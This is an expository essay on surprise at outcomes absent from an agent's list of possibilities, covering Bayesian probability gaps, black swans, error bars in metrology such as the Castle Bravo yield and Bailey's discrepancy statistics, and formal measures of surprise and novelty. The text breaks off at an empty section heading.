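# Surprise at outcomes missing from an agent's list of possibilities, and how it differs from measurement uncertainty

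## What it means for an outcome to be on an agent's list

An agent's list of possibilities, which decision theorists also call a possibility set or state space, consists of the outcomes that she has thought of and regards as possible. A person betting on roulette has in mind a set of numbered pockets, and a conservationist deciding whether to release an insect has in mind a few things the insect might do. The agent needs such a list before she can assign probabilities to what may happen. An outcome missing from the list can still occur, and her surprise when it does differs in kind from her surprise at an outcome that she listed but thought unlikely. It also has little to do with measurement uncertainty, which is the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to a measured quantity, given the effects the measurer has recognized. A wider spread covers more values of the same quantity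 but does not add a different kind of outcome.

How much thought puts an outcome on the list is partly a matter of convention. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use a practical test: an agent is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. One of their examples is a stylized version of an Australian episode of the 1920s. A conservationist wants to be rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and can either release a moth that may eat it or go on uprooting the plants by hand. She lists two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it does not. It has not occurred to her that the moth might take to native plants and become a pest itself. (The real moth did eradicate the cactus. Some other introduced pest controls in Australia ended badly.)

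A person can miss a possibility because she has never conceived of it or because it doesn't come to mind when she is deciding. Early industrialists had no concept of a global greenhouse effect, while someone choosing a career may know that jobs affect health but not think of it at the time. Steele and Stefánsson count both as limited awareness, since both distort the decision. The difference matters more for a theory of belief. A possibility that has slipped someone's mind may still have a probability she gave it earlier, but an outcome she has never thought of has no probability, not even zero. Only an outcome she has never thought of is unlisted in the strict sense.

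### Credences, conditioning and the trouble with zero

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard Bayesian account, in which an agent's credences in a set of mutually exclusive possibilities should add up to 1, and her credence in a broader proposition should equal the sum of her credences in the possibilities that make it true. The account assumes the possibilities are jointly exhaustive, meaning that one of them must hold, and most of the trouble with unlisted outcomes comes from this assumption.

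Conditioning is the rule for revising credences on learning that a listed proposition, E, is true. The agent drops every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. Take a player at a European roulette wheel, which has 37 pockets numbered 0 to 36, and suppose she gives each a credence of 1/37. The ball lands out of her sight, and the croupier tells her only that the number is above 30. She drops 31 pockets to zero and multiplies the other six by 37/6, so that each now has 1/6. In symbols, her new credence in any proposition X is

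Cr′(X) = Cr(X and E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is not zero.

This procedure cannot raise a credence above zero. If Cr(X) is 0, then Cr(X and E) is also 0, because "X and E" cannot be more probable than X alone, and 0 divided by any positive number is 0. If the agent learns that X is true, E is the same proposition as X, and the formula gives 0/0. Multiplying both sides by Cr(E) turns the requirement into Cr′(X) × 0 = 0, which every number satisfies, so the rule does not determine her new credence in X.

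An agent who has never considered an outcome X has no Cr(X), so she cannot begin the calculation. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls this a probability gap. On the betting interpretation of credence, an agent who gives X a credence of 0 regards zero as the fair price for a bet on X, whereas an agent with a gap has no fair price for it. A gap need not be a fault of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some Bayesians require only that the credences an agent has could be extended to a full probability assignment, so she may have no credence about some things.

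Philosophers have proposed repairs for the problem of zero, but these do not help with gaps. Regularity is the norm that an agent should never give credence 0 to a logically consistent proposition. An agent who obeyed it would have no ruled-out outcomes, that is, outcomes she has thought of and judged impossible. But the norm applies only to propositions to which she assigns a credence. (It also conflicts with conditioning, which gives credence 0 to the negation of whatever one learns.) Hájek prefers to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by the ratio above. A player who is certain that the wheel is European, and so gives 00 no chance, can then still hold that if 00 were to come up, the wheel would be American. A player who has never thought of 00 has no such view, since she could not state the condition.

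An outcome can have probability zero and still be possible. If someone throws an infinitely fine dart at the interval from 0 to 1, with no part of it favored, every point has probability zero, yet the dart lands on one of them. An outcome is therefore ruled out when the agent judges that it cannot happen, and its zero probability follows from that judgment. This distinction seldom matters when the list is finite, like the pockets of a roulette wheel.

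### Six places for a possible answer

The example of the 00 pocket comes from Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde's *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, published in 2017 as *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction*. They start with a gap in someone's knowledge, such as where the ball will land on the next spin, and collect every answer that anyone in the relevant community could conceivably take to be true. They then sort the answers into six classes by whether each is really possible, which depends on the wheel and not on anyone's opinion; whether the person has consciously imagined it; and, if she has, whether she regards it as possible. An American wheel has both a 0 and a 00, while a European wheel has only a 0, so 00 can fall into any of the six classes, depending on the wheel and the player.

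| The player's attitude to 00 | American wheel (00 can come up) | European wheel (00 cannot come up) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined and regarded as possible | She knows that the wheel is American | She mistakes the wheel for an American one |
| Imagined and regarded as impossible | She mistakes the wheel for a European one | She knows that the wheel is European |
| Not imagined | She has never heard of American wheels | She has never heard of American wheels |

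A person's list consists of the answers she has imagined and regards as possible. Faulkner and colleagues call this her subjective space of possibilities.

A roulette player who knows only European wheels might sit down at an American one, which also has a 00. Her 37 credences of 1/37 add up to 1 and break no Bayesian norm, so checking them would not reveal a mistake. Yet on a fair American wheel, 00 comes up one time in 38, as often as any other number. Feduzi and Runde make the same point in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns* with a seven-sided die. A 7 may come up on one roll in seven, but it would astonish a gambler who had never heard of such dice and would not surprise someone who knew what was being rolled.

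Faulkner and colleagues' classification is awkward when the matter is already settled, because it then allows only one really possible answer, the true one. Suppose a player is betting on a roulette ball that has come to rest under a cover. She lists all 38 pockets, which is sensible given what she knows, but on their definition she is wrong about 37 of them. The errors that matter for surprise are omissions, though, and the classification clearly separates answers the person dismissed from answers she never thought of.

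Three different events at this roulette table could each be called a surprise. First, the number 17 may come up five times in a row. A player who treats the spins as independent gave that sequence a credence of (1/37)⁵, about one in 69 million, but it was on her list and she can condition on it like any other. Second, an outcome that the player had ruled out may occur. The ball might land in 00 when she knew about both kinds of wheel and was certain that this one was European, or 12 might come up when she was convinced, after three 12s in a row, that it could not come again. She cannot condition on either outcome, but she can see at once which assumption to give up. Third, the ball may land in 00 when the player has never heard of it. She is worse off, because she has no credence to correct and no assumption that she remembers making, and she first has to take in that such a pocket exists.

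### Unknown unknowns and black swans

Engineers were already speaking of "unknown unknowns" in the 1950s, but Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous. At a briefing on February 12, 2002, transcribed in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asked whether any evidence indicated that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered that there are known knowns, known unknowns, and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know." Someone then asked whether the Iraq question was an unknown unknown, and he declined to say. It could hardly have been one, because the reporter had just asked about it and everyone in the room could have stated both possible answers.

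The phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Faulkner and colleagues use it for a gap in knowledge that a person does not know she has, because the question has never occurred to her. Her list of answers to that question is therefore empty. Feduzi and Runde use it for an event that she does not imagine, which may well be an answer to a question she has asked, as 00 is. Feduzi and Runde also co-wrote the paper with Faulkner, so the same writers have used the phrase in both senses.

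Whether a list of possible answers can have gaps depends a good deal on how the question is put, as some examples that Faulkner and colleagues take from the economist John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1937, show. A European war either breaks out or does not, so anyone's list of answers is complete, even though much that nobody has thought to ask about may bear on the answer. The price of copper in twenty years' time is a number, and someone who sets her range too narrowly has probably thought of the higher prices and dismissed them, so they are ruled out rather than unlisted. The question about the position of private wealth-holders in 1970 was so loosely framed, and the date so far off, that some of its answers were probably beyond anyone's imagining. A catch-all entry meaning "none of the above" can always close such gaps, but nobody can describe what it contains.

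Nassim Taleb's "black swan" fits this scheme less neatly. The prologue to his book *The Black Swan* (2007) gives it three attributes: it lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. Only the first attribute concerns the agent's list. Faulkner and colleagues apply the term to any outcome that was really possible but not on the person's list, whether she had ruled it out or never imagined it. Feduzi and Runde apply it only to outcomes she never imagined. The history of the term supports the broader reading, because Europeans had thought of black swans and ruled them out. Before a Dutch party came upon the birds in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century, Europeans had a figure of speech, at least as old as the Roman poet Juvenal,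 that treated a black swan as an impossibility.

Taleb uses the term "black swan" inconsistently. He sums up its first attribute as "rarity", which would include outcomes that were already on the agent's list with a low credence. Yet the book's *Glossary* uses a separate term, Gray Swans, for extreme events that one can partly take into account, such as earthquakes and stock market crashes. In a passage quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers, he also reserves black swans for unknown unknowns. He insists that the category is relative to the observer, so the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Others had also imagined such attacks. Feduzi and Runde point out that the North American air defense command had run simulations of airliners striking the World Trade Center and the Pentagon.

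### The urn

Feduzi and Runde also describe someone who wants to estimate the proportion of red balls in an urn that she believes holds only red and black ones. Suppose that no other color has crossed her mind. She draws six red balls and four black, uses these proportions to set her credences for the next draw at 0.6 for red and 0.4 for black, and then draws a yellow ball.

Feduzi and Runde write that a Bayesian "would grind to a halt" at this point. She cannot condition on "the ball is yellow" because she never assigned it a credence. Describing the ball in terms she already had, as "neither red nor black", does not help, because that description has a credence of 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0 and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. She has to start over with a longer list and new credences. Bayes' rule plays no part in that step, so Feduzi and Runde deny that it counts as Bayesian learning.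 The theory presupposes that an agent has discovered every possibility before the first ball is drawn.

Her credences in red and black already add up to 1, so any credence she gives to yellow must be taken from them. Conditioning does not determine how much to take. It also does not determine whether her credences in red and black should stay in the ratio 6 to 4, as a rule called reverse Bayesianism requires, or whether an urn that can produce a yellow ball is so different from the one she had in mind that the first ten draws are now only weak evidence.

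## Why measurement uncertainty does not cover what was left off the list

The person drawing from the urn could have put an error bar on her estimate. With six red balls in ten draws, she would estimate that 60% of the balls are red, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 30% to 90% red. But she is assuming that every ball that isn't red is black, so even widening the range to 0 to 100% would not account for yellow balls.

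Physicists and engineers take far more care over their error bars, but these have the same limit.

### How a measurement uncertainty is put together

The international rules for calculating an error bar are in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), better known as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. JCGM's newer introduction to its guidance (2023) still lists this document as the part that covers the calculation below.

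The measurer begins with an equation for the quantity she wants in terms of everything she thinks might affect the result, such as the instrument's readings, its calibration and the temperature of the room. She then gives each of these inputs a standard uncertainty, which is a standard deviation. If she can measure an input repeatedly, she calculates its uncertainty statistically. The mean of n readings with a standard deviation s has a standard uncertainty of s/√n, so for twenty temperature readings with a standard deviation of 1.49°C, it is 1.49/√20, or 0.33°C. For other inputs she relies on judgment, drawing on calibration certificates, manufacturers' specifications or experience. If she knows only that an error is no larger than some amount a in either direction, she can treat every value in that interval as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of a/√3.

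When the sources are independent and each shifts the result by its own full amount, the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

In one of the Guide's examples, a digital voltmeter measures 0.928571 volts. The scatter of repeated readings contributes 12 microvolts (millionths of a volt) of uncertainty. The manufacturer's specification allows an error of up to 15 microvolts either way, which contributes 15/√3, or 8.7 microvolts. The combined uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²), about 15 microvolts.

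Suppose that, unknown to the measurer, the junctions in her wiring add 50 microvolts to every reading. All the readings shift equally, so their scatter does not change, and the specification covers the voltmeter but not the wiring. Her sum therefore has no term for the wiring, and her combined uncertainty is still 15 microvolts, although the result is wrong by more than three times that. If she took a thousand more readings, the 12 from scatter would shrink and the total would fall towards 8.7, so the result would look better while the error stayed at 50. Had she known that such junctions can generate a voltage, and judged that it might be anything up to 60 microvolts either way, she would have added a third term of 60/√3, or 34.6. The combined uncertainty would then have been about 38 microvolts, and an error of 50 would not have been surprising.

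JCGM writes that "an unrecognized systematic effect cannot be taken into account" in the uncertainty, although it contributes to the error, and that a small uncertainty therefore does not guarantee a small error. The calculation assumes that the measurer has made every effort to identify the significant effects and has corrected for those she found. It also does not allow for blunders, such as a miscopied figure.

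The committee rejects enlarging every uncertainty a little to be safe, partly because other people will use the figure in their own calculations and need a best estimate, and partly because overstated uncertainties cost money too, for instance when a manufacturer scraps good products. It does allow a measurer to include an error whose size nobody has measured, by describing it with a probability distribution, however crude, and adding it like any other term. But she can do this only for an error she has thought of and acknowledges might exist and might matter.

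### Values and causes

A defender of error bars can reasonably reply that no reading is missing from the list. Measurers commonly describe their uncertainty with a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has some density at every number, however far out. On this view, the voltmeter's user had merely judged a 50-microvolt error very improbable, and her surprise on discovering it was the ordinary kind, felt when a listed outcome with low credence occurs.

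As far as values go, this is correct. A list of every number includes every possible reading, so she can condition on whatever the instrument displays. But her model also lists possible causes of the reading, and it includes only three: the voltage itself, random scatter and the voltmeter's error. Suppose a colleague measures the same voltage with different wiring and gets a result 50 microvolts lower. By conditioning, she may conclude that the voltage drifted between the two sessions, or that one of the meters is at the edge of its specification. She cannot conclude that the wiring is responsible, because she has no credence in that explanation to raise. A much wider bell curve would not help her, and it might do harm, because the gap would no longer look odd and she would have less reason to investigate.

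The missing cause matters because it has other effects. Someone who knows about the wiring can replace it, and will suspect every earlier measurement that relied on it. A wider range of voltages would give no reason to do either.

A list of values can be incomplete even if it includes every number. A bell curve for an object's mass, for example, leaves out the possibility that the object does not exist. In *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, Hatfield (2022) mentions halos, the clumps of dark matter in which astronomers believe galaxies form. If dark matter does not exist, which he considers unlikely but possible, then estimates of a halo's mass are meaningless and no value on the curve is right.

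### The Castle Bravo test

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at 5 to 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing trawler.

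The usual explanation concerns the fuel, which contained two isotopes of lithium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the reaction produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that takes part in fusion. The designers supposedly assumed that lithium-7 was inert, but fast neutrons can make tritium from it as well. If so, their list of reactions was incomplete, even though their list of possible yields was good. A forecaster who had widened the prediction to anything from 1 to 20 megatons would have included the actual yield but still known nothing about lithium-7. She would have had no reason to think that this isotope, which makes up more than nine-tenths of natural lithium, could supply some of the tritium in the next bomb and save part of the expense of enriching lithium-6.

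The story is probably wrong, though it illustrates the point well. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the explanation false. Calculations with modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where both work, show that lithium-7 reactions contributed little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick can only speculate about other weaknesses in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials respond to extreme pressure, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

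Bates and Chadwick acknowledge that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. The first report they could find of tritium from this reaction appeared in March, the month of the test. It put the cross section, a measure of how readily the reaction occurs, at 50 millibarns. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 325 ± 75, and the modern value of 302 is well within that range. The March figure covered only one of the routes by which the reaction can happen, and no error bar on it would have allowed for the others. Even so, Bates and Chadwick judge that physicists should have expected the reaction from what they already knew by 1954. And if the designers did assume that lithium-7 would not react, they had ruled the reaction out, not left it off their list.

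Physicists have known the yield for seventy years but still cannot say for certain what the prediction left out or got wrong. A wide enough predicted range would have included 15 megatons, but it would not have shown what was missing or wrong.

### How often published error bars fail

If measurers often overlook causes, their results should disagree more than their error bars allow. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, tested this on some 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each with at least five independent measurements. He took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty:

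z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If the error bars were right and the errors followed a bell curve, z would exceed 2 in about 5% of comparisons and 5 in fewer than one in a million. The actual rates, with each measurement weighted equally, were much higher.

| Field | Measurements | Quantities | z above 2 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 14,097 | 617 | 35% | 12% |
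| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 1,437 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 864 | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 5,580 | 310 | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 320 | 7 | 22% | 7.8% |
| Bell curve, for comparison | | | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

Large disagreements occur even for important quantities, since the physical constants include the speed of light and Newton's gravitational constant. In most fields the pattern is much the same for results since 2000, so old and clumsy experiments do not explain it. Expertise helps in some areas. Among six leading national standards laboratories, Bailey found that large disagreements were much rarer for physical standards such as length and mass, but still common for chemical analyses.

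Researchers often never learn why a measurement went wrong, but some of the causes they have found were things nobody had thought to consider. During the Large Electron Positron collider's first five years, physicists measured the mass of the Z boson without considering the effect of local trains. Better monitoring then revealed unexpected variations in the accelerator's magnetic field, which they eventually traced to current leaking from electric railway lines and flowing through the vacuum pipe. In 1996 a team at Germany's national metrology institute published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and it took eight years to find the mistaken assumption about part of the apparatus. At the US national metrology institute, a ring that positioned radioactive samples slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of half-lives.

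Other failures have different causes. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352, give or take 0.82, when the true value in the same units was about 31. Bailey considers this an obvious mistake. In other cases, researchers may have recognized a source of error but underestimated it. A failure rate includes all of these failures, so it is not a count of unlisted causes.

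Something besides uniform overconfidence is producing the very large disagreements between measurements in nuclear physics. If physicists had listed every source of error but consistently made their error bars too short, the z values would follow a bell curve that was too wide. A curve wide enough to put 16% of comparisons beyond 2 would put only about one in 2,200 beyond 5, but the actual figure is one in 30. Bailey suggests that the cause is how researchers search for errors. They repeat a measurement under changed conditions and look for inconsistencies, which tends to expose large unknown effects, but they can make only a few truly independent checks, so some large effects go undetected. His model reproduces the observed pattern, though other mechanisms might do so too.

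Failure rates can also understate the problem. Laboratories that use the same method share its hidden faults, so they may all agree on a wrong number. Bailey therefore treats past disagreement as only a lower bound on how heavy the tails are. He also found that physics results agree better when they are published close together in time, a sign that common methods or expectations are biasing them. Even when laboratories disagree, the scatter shows only that something is missing, not what it is. Chemists call scatter beyond the stated uncertainties "dark uncertainty". In six of 28 international comparisons that Bailey cites, the results scattered more than five times as widely as the stated uncertainties implied.

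### Widening the range to allow for unknown unknowns

Hatfield asks whether such disagreement could at least correct the error bars. He uses "unknown unknown" for anything that researchers neither included in their model nor otherwise anticipated. He compares two methods that cosmologists devised when measurements of the universe's expansion disagreed.

If one instrument gives −1 and another gives +1, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.5, the usual Bayesian calculation multiplies the two curves together and gives 0 ± 0.35. This is narrower than either original, although the readings differ by almost three times the standard uncertainty of their difference. In 1996, Press proposed allowing each instrument to be either right or wrong. A wrong instrument's reading carries no information, so the analyst falls back on what she believed before. She averages over every combination of right and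 wrong instruments and over the unknown probability that an instrument is right. Bernal and Peacock's 2018 method treats every instrument as informative but allows its curve to be off-center and have the wrong width, by amounts that the analyst estimates along with the quantity itself.

Hatfield tried both methods on three problems in physics. The methods typically doubled the width of the central range and raised the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude. One problem was to estimate the laser energy needed for fusion to reach ignition, the point at which it releases more energy than goes in. Starting from an illustrative estimate of 10 ± 1 megajoules, the usual calculation gave a 90% range of 9 to 12. Press's method gave 7 to 33, and Bernal and Peacock's gave 4 to 73. After he wrote this, a shot at the National Ignition Facility in California on August 8, 2021 used a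 laser of about 2 megajoules and produced about ten times as much energy as the previous best. The result suggested that ignition might take much less energy than some had feared, a possibility to which both methods had given more probability than the usual calculation.

The methods do best when the failure is of the kind they assume. In a simulation, Hatfield generated 100 sets of four measurements and replaced one measurement in each set with a random value. Press's method came close to the truth in 90% of the trials, Bernal and Peacock's in 41% and the usual calculation in 40%. But Press's method assumes that each measurement is either sound or worthless, as was the case in this simulation. If several instruments shared a hidden fault, both methods could go wrong. The fusion analysis also had fixed limits of 2 and 100 megajoules, so anything outside them had zero probability. Hatfield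 describes ways in which either limit could be wrong.

Neither method identifies the physical source of a discrepancy. Someone deciding how large a laser to build could still use the wider ranges, because that decision depends on a value, but an engineer could not use them to find out why the last laser fell short.

### Bad luck and changed circumstances

Failure rates and widened ranges rest on past experience, so they are useful only if future errors resemble past ones. Economists have particular reason to doubt this, since the economy changes while they study it. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry (2011) distinguishes three kinds of unpredictability. Intrinsic unpredictability is ordinary random variation in a known distribution, as with dice. Instance unpredictability arises when a known distribution has fat tails. The forecaster then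 knows how probable a huge deviation is, but not when it will come or how big it will be. Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the distribution itself shifts, in a way and at a time nobody anticipated.

Hendry compares intrinsic and instance unpredictability to known unknowns, since the forecaster can calculate the probabilities beforehand. He compares extrinsic unpredictability to unknown unknowns because those probabilities can't be calculated in advance. He interprets Taleb's black swans as draws from a fat-tailed distribution, which would make them listed outcomes with low credences. The large disagreements between measurements look like instance unpredictability too. A statistician can expect a few percent of comparisons in nuclear physics to be wildly discrepant without knowing which ones or why. The physicists at the collider had not listed the stray railway current as a possible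 cause, but errors of that general kind occur at a fairly steady rate.

A single extreme result may look the same whether it comes from a fat tail or from a shift in the mean, but later results will differ. The next draw from a fat-tailed distribution will probably be ordinary, whereas results after a shift cluster around the new mean and keep looking extreme by the old standard. A forecaster whose only explanation is bad luck will keep expecting a return to normal. One of Hendry's examples is the average age at death, which has risen from around 40 to around 80 since 1400. People in 1400 knew that a person could live to 80, so that age was on anyone's list, but they could not have listed the modern medicine that helped make it ordinary.

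A shift can be on an agent's list of possibilities and still be unanticipated. An economist may have thought of a banking crisis but had no idea when one would come. Afterward she can often identify what changed, and Hendry points out that adding the responsible variable may greatly improve her model's fit to past data. This won't improve her forecasts unless she can also predict when that variable will shift again.

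## How surprise is measured, and what each measure says about an unlisted outcome

A forecaster who could measure her surprise would know when her beliefs need more than a small adjustment. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compare 18 measures of surprise that neuroscientists and psychologists use to explain brain activity, learning and memory. The urn is a convenient test of these measures. The person drawing from it gives red a credence of 0.6 and black 0.4, then draws a yellow ball.

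### Surprisal

Surprisal, or Shannon surprise, is the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent gave to what happened:

S = −log₂ p

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome that is certain has a surprisal of 0, an outcome with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The surprisals of independent events add up, so five 17s in a row at roulette have a surprisal of 5 × 5.2, or 26 bits.

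In the urn, red has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and black 1.32 bits. The surprisal of yellow depends on why she did not expect it. If she had thought of yellow balls and ruled them out, p is 0 and the surprisal is infinite. If she had never thought of them, there is no p to put into the formula, so yellow has no surprisal. A computer program might treat every missing entry as a zero and report infinity in both cases, but in the second case she never judged yellow to be impossible.

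A single infinite surprisal also makes the average infinite. Hampel (2011) points out in *Potential Surprises* that an agent minimizes her average surprisal by using the true probabilities. Suppose the urn is 54% red, 36% black and 10% yellow. Someone who knew this would average 1.34 bits per draw. Someone who had ruled out yellow would have an infinite average, however good her other credences were.

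An agent can observe an outcome with high surprisal and learn nothing from it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, give the example of a dartboard on which every landing point is equally improbable and none is surprising. One correction they discuss subtracts the surprisal of the most probable outcome. Every number on a fair roulette wheel then scores 0 bits instead of 5.2, and in the urn, red scores 0 and black 0.58. Yellow's score is still infinite or undefined.

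### Measures of how far beliefs move

Other measures depend on what the agent believes about the urn itself. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that the urn is two-thirds red and 0.5 that it is one-third red. Each red ball she draws doubles the odds that the urn is two-thirds red, and each black ball halves them. After six red and four black, the odds are 4 to 1, so her credences are 0.8 and 0.2. Her credence that the next ball is red is then 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, the same value used above.

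Bayesian surprise is the distance between her beliefs before and after an observation. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums the following over all her hypotheses:

(credence before) × log₂(credence before / credence after)

Another red ball would move her credence in the redder urn from 0.8 to 8/9, for a Bayesian surprise of 0.05 bits. A black ball would move it to 2/3, for 0.06 bits. Wang and colleagues swap "before" and "after", which gives 0.04 bits for the red ball and 0.07 for the black. On the dartboard, the Bayesian surprise is zero, because a player who understands the board learns nothing from another dart.

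The calculation is undefined for a yellow ball. Both versions of the urn give yellow a probability of zero, so she cannot condition on it and has no updated belief to compare with the old one. Modirshanechi and colleagues' formulas also give no defined value. If the urn itself does not change, Bayesian surprise equals the average surprisal under her separate hypotheses minus her overall surprisal, which for yellow is infinity minus infinity.

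Two further measures compare the agent with someone less informed. One, confidence-corrected surprise, is the distance between the agent's present belief and the belief that a novice with no initial preference between the hypotheses would form from this one ball. A black ball scores 0.66 bits and a red one only 0.06, because the agent is already fairly confident that the urn is the redder one. The measure responds to the criticism that Bayesian surprise shrinks as evidence accumulates, so that an experienced observer hardly reacts to a single odd result. But the novice has the same two hypotheses as the agent, and so cannot update on a yellow ball either.

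Bayes factor surprise is the probability of the observation under her original belief divided by its probability under her present one. She began with 0.5 for each color, so red scores 0.83 and black 1.25. The measure is designed to detect abrupt changes. If she thinks there is a 10% chance before each draw that someone has switched the urn, a black ball raises that to about 12% and a red ball lowers it to about 8.5%. She gives more weight to restarting from her original belief when a switch is more probable. Restarting would help with an outcome she once allowed and later ruled out, but not with yellow, because her original belief listed the same two colors.

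| Measure | Red | Black | Yellow, if she had ruled it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.74 bits | 1.32 bits | infinite |
| State prediction error (1 − p) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.05 bits | 0.06 bits | undefined |
| Postdictive surprise (change in her predictions for the next ball) | 0.003 bits | 0.006 bits | undefined |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | 0.06 bits | 0.66 bits | undefined |
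| Bayes factor surprise | 0.83 | 1.25 | undefined |

If she had never thought of yellow, none of these measures would have a value. The infinite surprisal of a ruled-out outcome has no special significance, either. The state prediction error for such an outcome is only 1, yet Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that this measure always ranks outcomes in the same order as surprisal.

### Why every measure needs a list

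Modirshanechi and colleagues sort the 18 definitions into four groups. Some measure the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, some the probability that the environment has changed, some the change in belief, and some correct for confidence. All 18 define surprise as a function of an observation, a cue that helped the agent predict it, and the agent's belief. The observation has to come from a set in the agent's model, which can contain anything but must be specified before the calculation begins. The framework lets the environment change without warning, but only to another state that the agent's starting belief already covered.

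Measures of error are a partial exception. If a forecaster predicts 20°C and the thermometer reads 60°C, the error is 40 degrees even if she never considered that temperature. This works because there are measurable distances between temperatures. Colors have to be assigned numbers first, and the error then depends on that arbitrary choice. If red counts as 1 and black as 0, her prediction is 0.6, and the error for yellow is 1.4 if yellow counts as 2 but 9.4 if it counts as 10. Even with a true quantity, the error is only a distance between values, like the 50 microvolts in the voltmeter example, and gives no information about an unlisted cause.

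### Novelty

Many studies use "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably, but Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that they are very different. Something is novel if the agent has not met it before, and surprising if it conflicts with what she expected. A visitor to a foreign city sees hundreds of new faces without being surprised by any of them. Five 17s in a row would surprise a roulette player even if she had seen the number 17 many times.

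An agent judges novelty from her memory rather than her credences. She has never drawn a yellow ball before, so yellow is new to her even if she never assigned it a probability. Novelty is therefore defined for unlisted outcomes, unlike surprisal. But it doesn't distinguish them from listed outcomes that are occurring for the first time, such as the first black ball she drew or the first 36 a player sees come up.

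People seem to use novelty and surprise differently. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with rare rewards and sudden changes of environment. It found that novelty drove participants' exploration before they first found a reward, whereas surprise made them learn faster. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) compared four models of exploration: seeking novelty, seeking information, seeking surprise, and exploring with none of these motives. It fitted the models to two-thirds of the participants and used them to predict the choices of the rest. Novelty-seeking was by far the most probable model for most people.

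### Mutual Information Surprise

Wang and colleagues' own measure also avoids the need for a prior probability. It applies to systems with inputs and outputs, such as a sensor that reports the pollution (output) at a chosen place (input). Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output:

I = H(output) − H(output given input)

Here H is entropy, the average surprisal. Wang and colleagues estimate I from the frequencies in the first n observations, then estimate it again after m more. Mutual Information Surprise is the change between the two estimates. A value that first appears among the new observations gets its own count.

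Mutual information requires an input that varies, so an illustration needs more than one urn. Suppose someone draws 60 balls from a left-hand urn, all red, and 60 from a right-hand urn, all black. Knowing the urn removes all doubt about the color, and the mutual information is 1 bit. She then draws 60 from a third urn. If they are all yellow, the mutual information rises to 1.58 bits. If they are 20 red, 20 black and 20 yellow, it falls to 0.86 bits. Yellow is equally new in both cases, but mutual information measures how well the inputs predict the outputs, so an unlisted outcome can raise or lower it.

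One of Wang and colleagues' simulations involves new outputs. They began with 100 samples from a function that gives the remainder when its input is divided by 10, using inputs up to 30. For inputs above 30, they lowered the function's outputs by 10, giving values that had not appeared before. Their measure rose well above its expected range, while Shannon and Bayesian surprise gave no consistent signal. But their measure also rose above that range when they reduced the noise and when they sampled the original function at distant inputs. To tell these cases apart, they check which entropy has changed. A rise in output entropy suggests a discovery, and in that case they recommend continuing as before, on the grounds that the sampling is already working.

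The test's designers set the number of possible outputs at 20 for this simulation and at 10 for the others. This helped the test, because those totals included the new values before any appeared. The procedure also requires at least two new observations, since a single one might be a mistake, so it would not flag the first yellow ball.

### Adding the missing entry with a small probability

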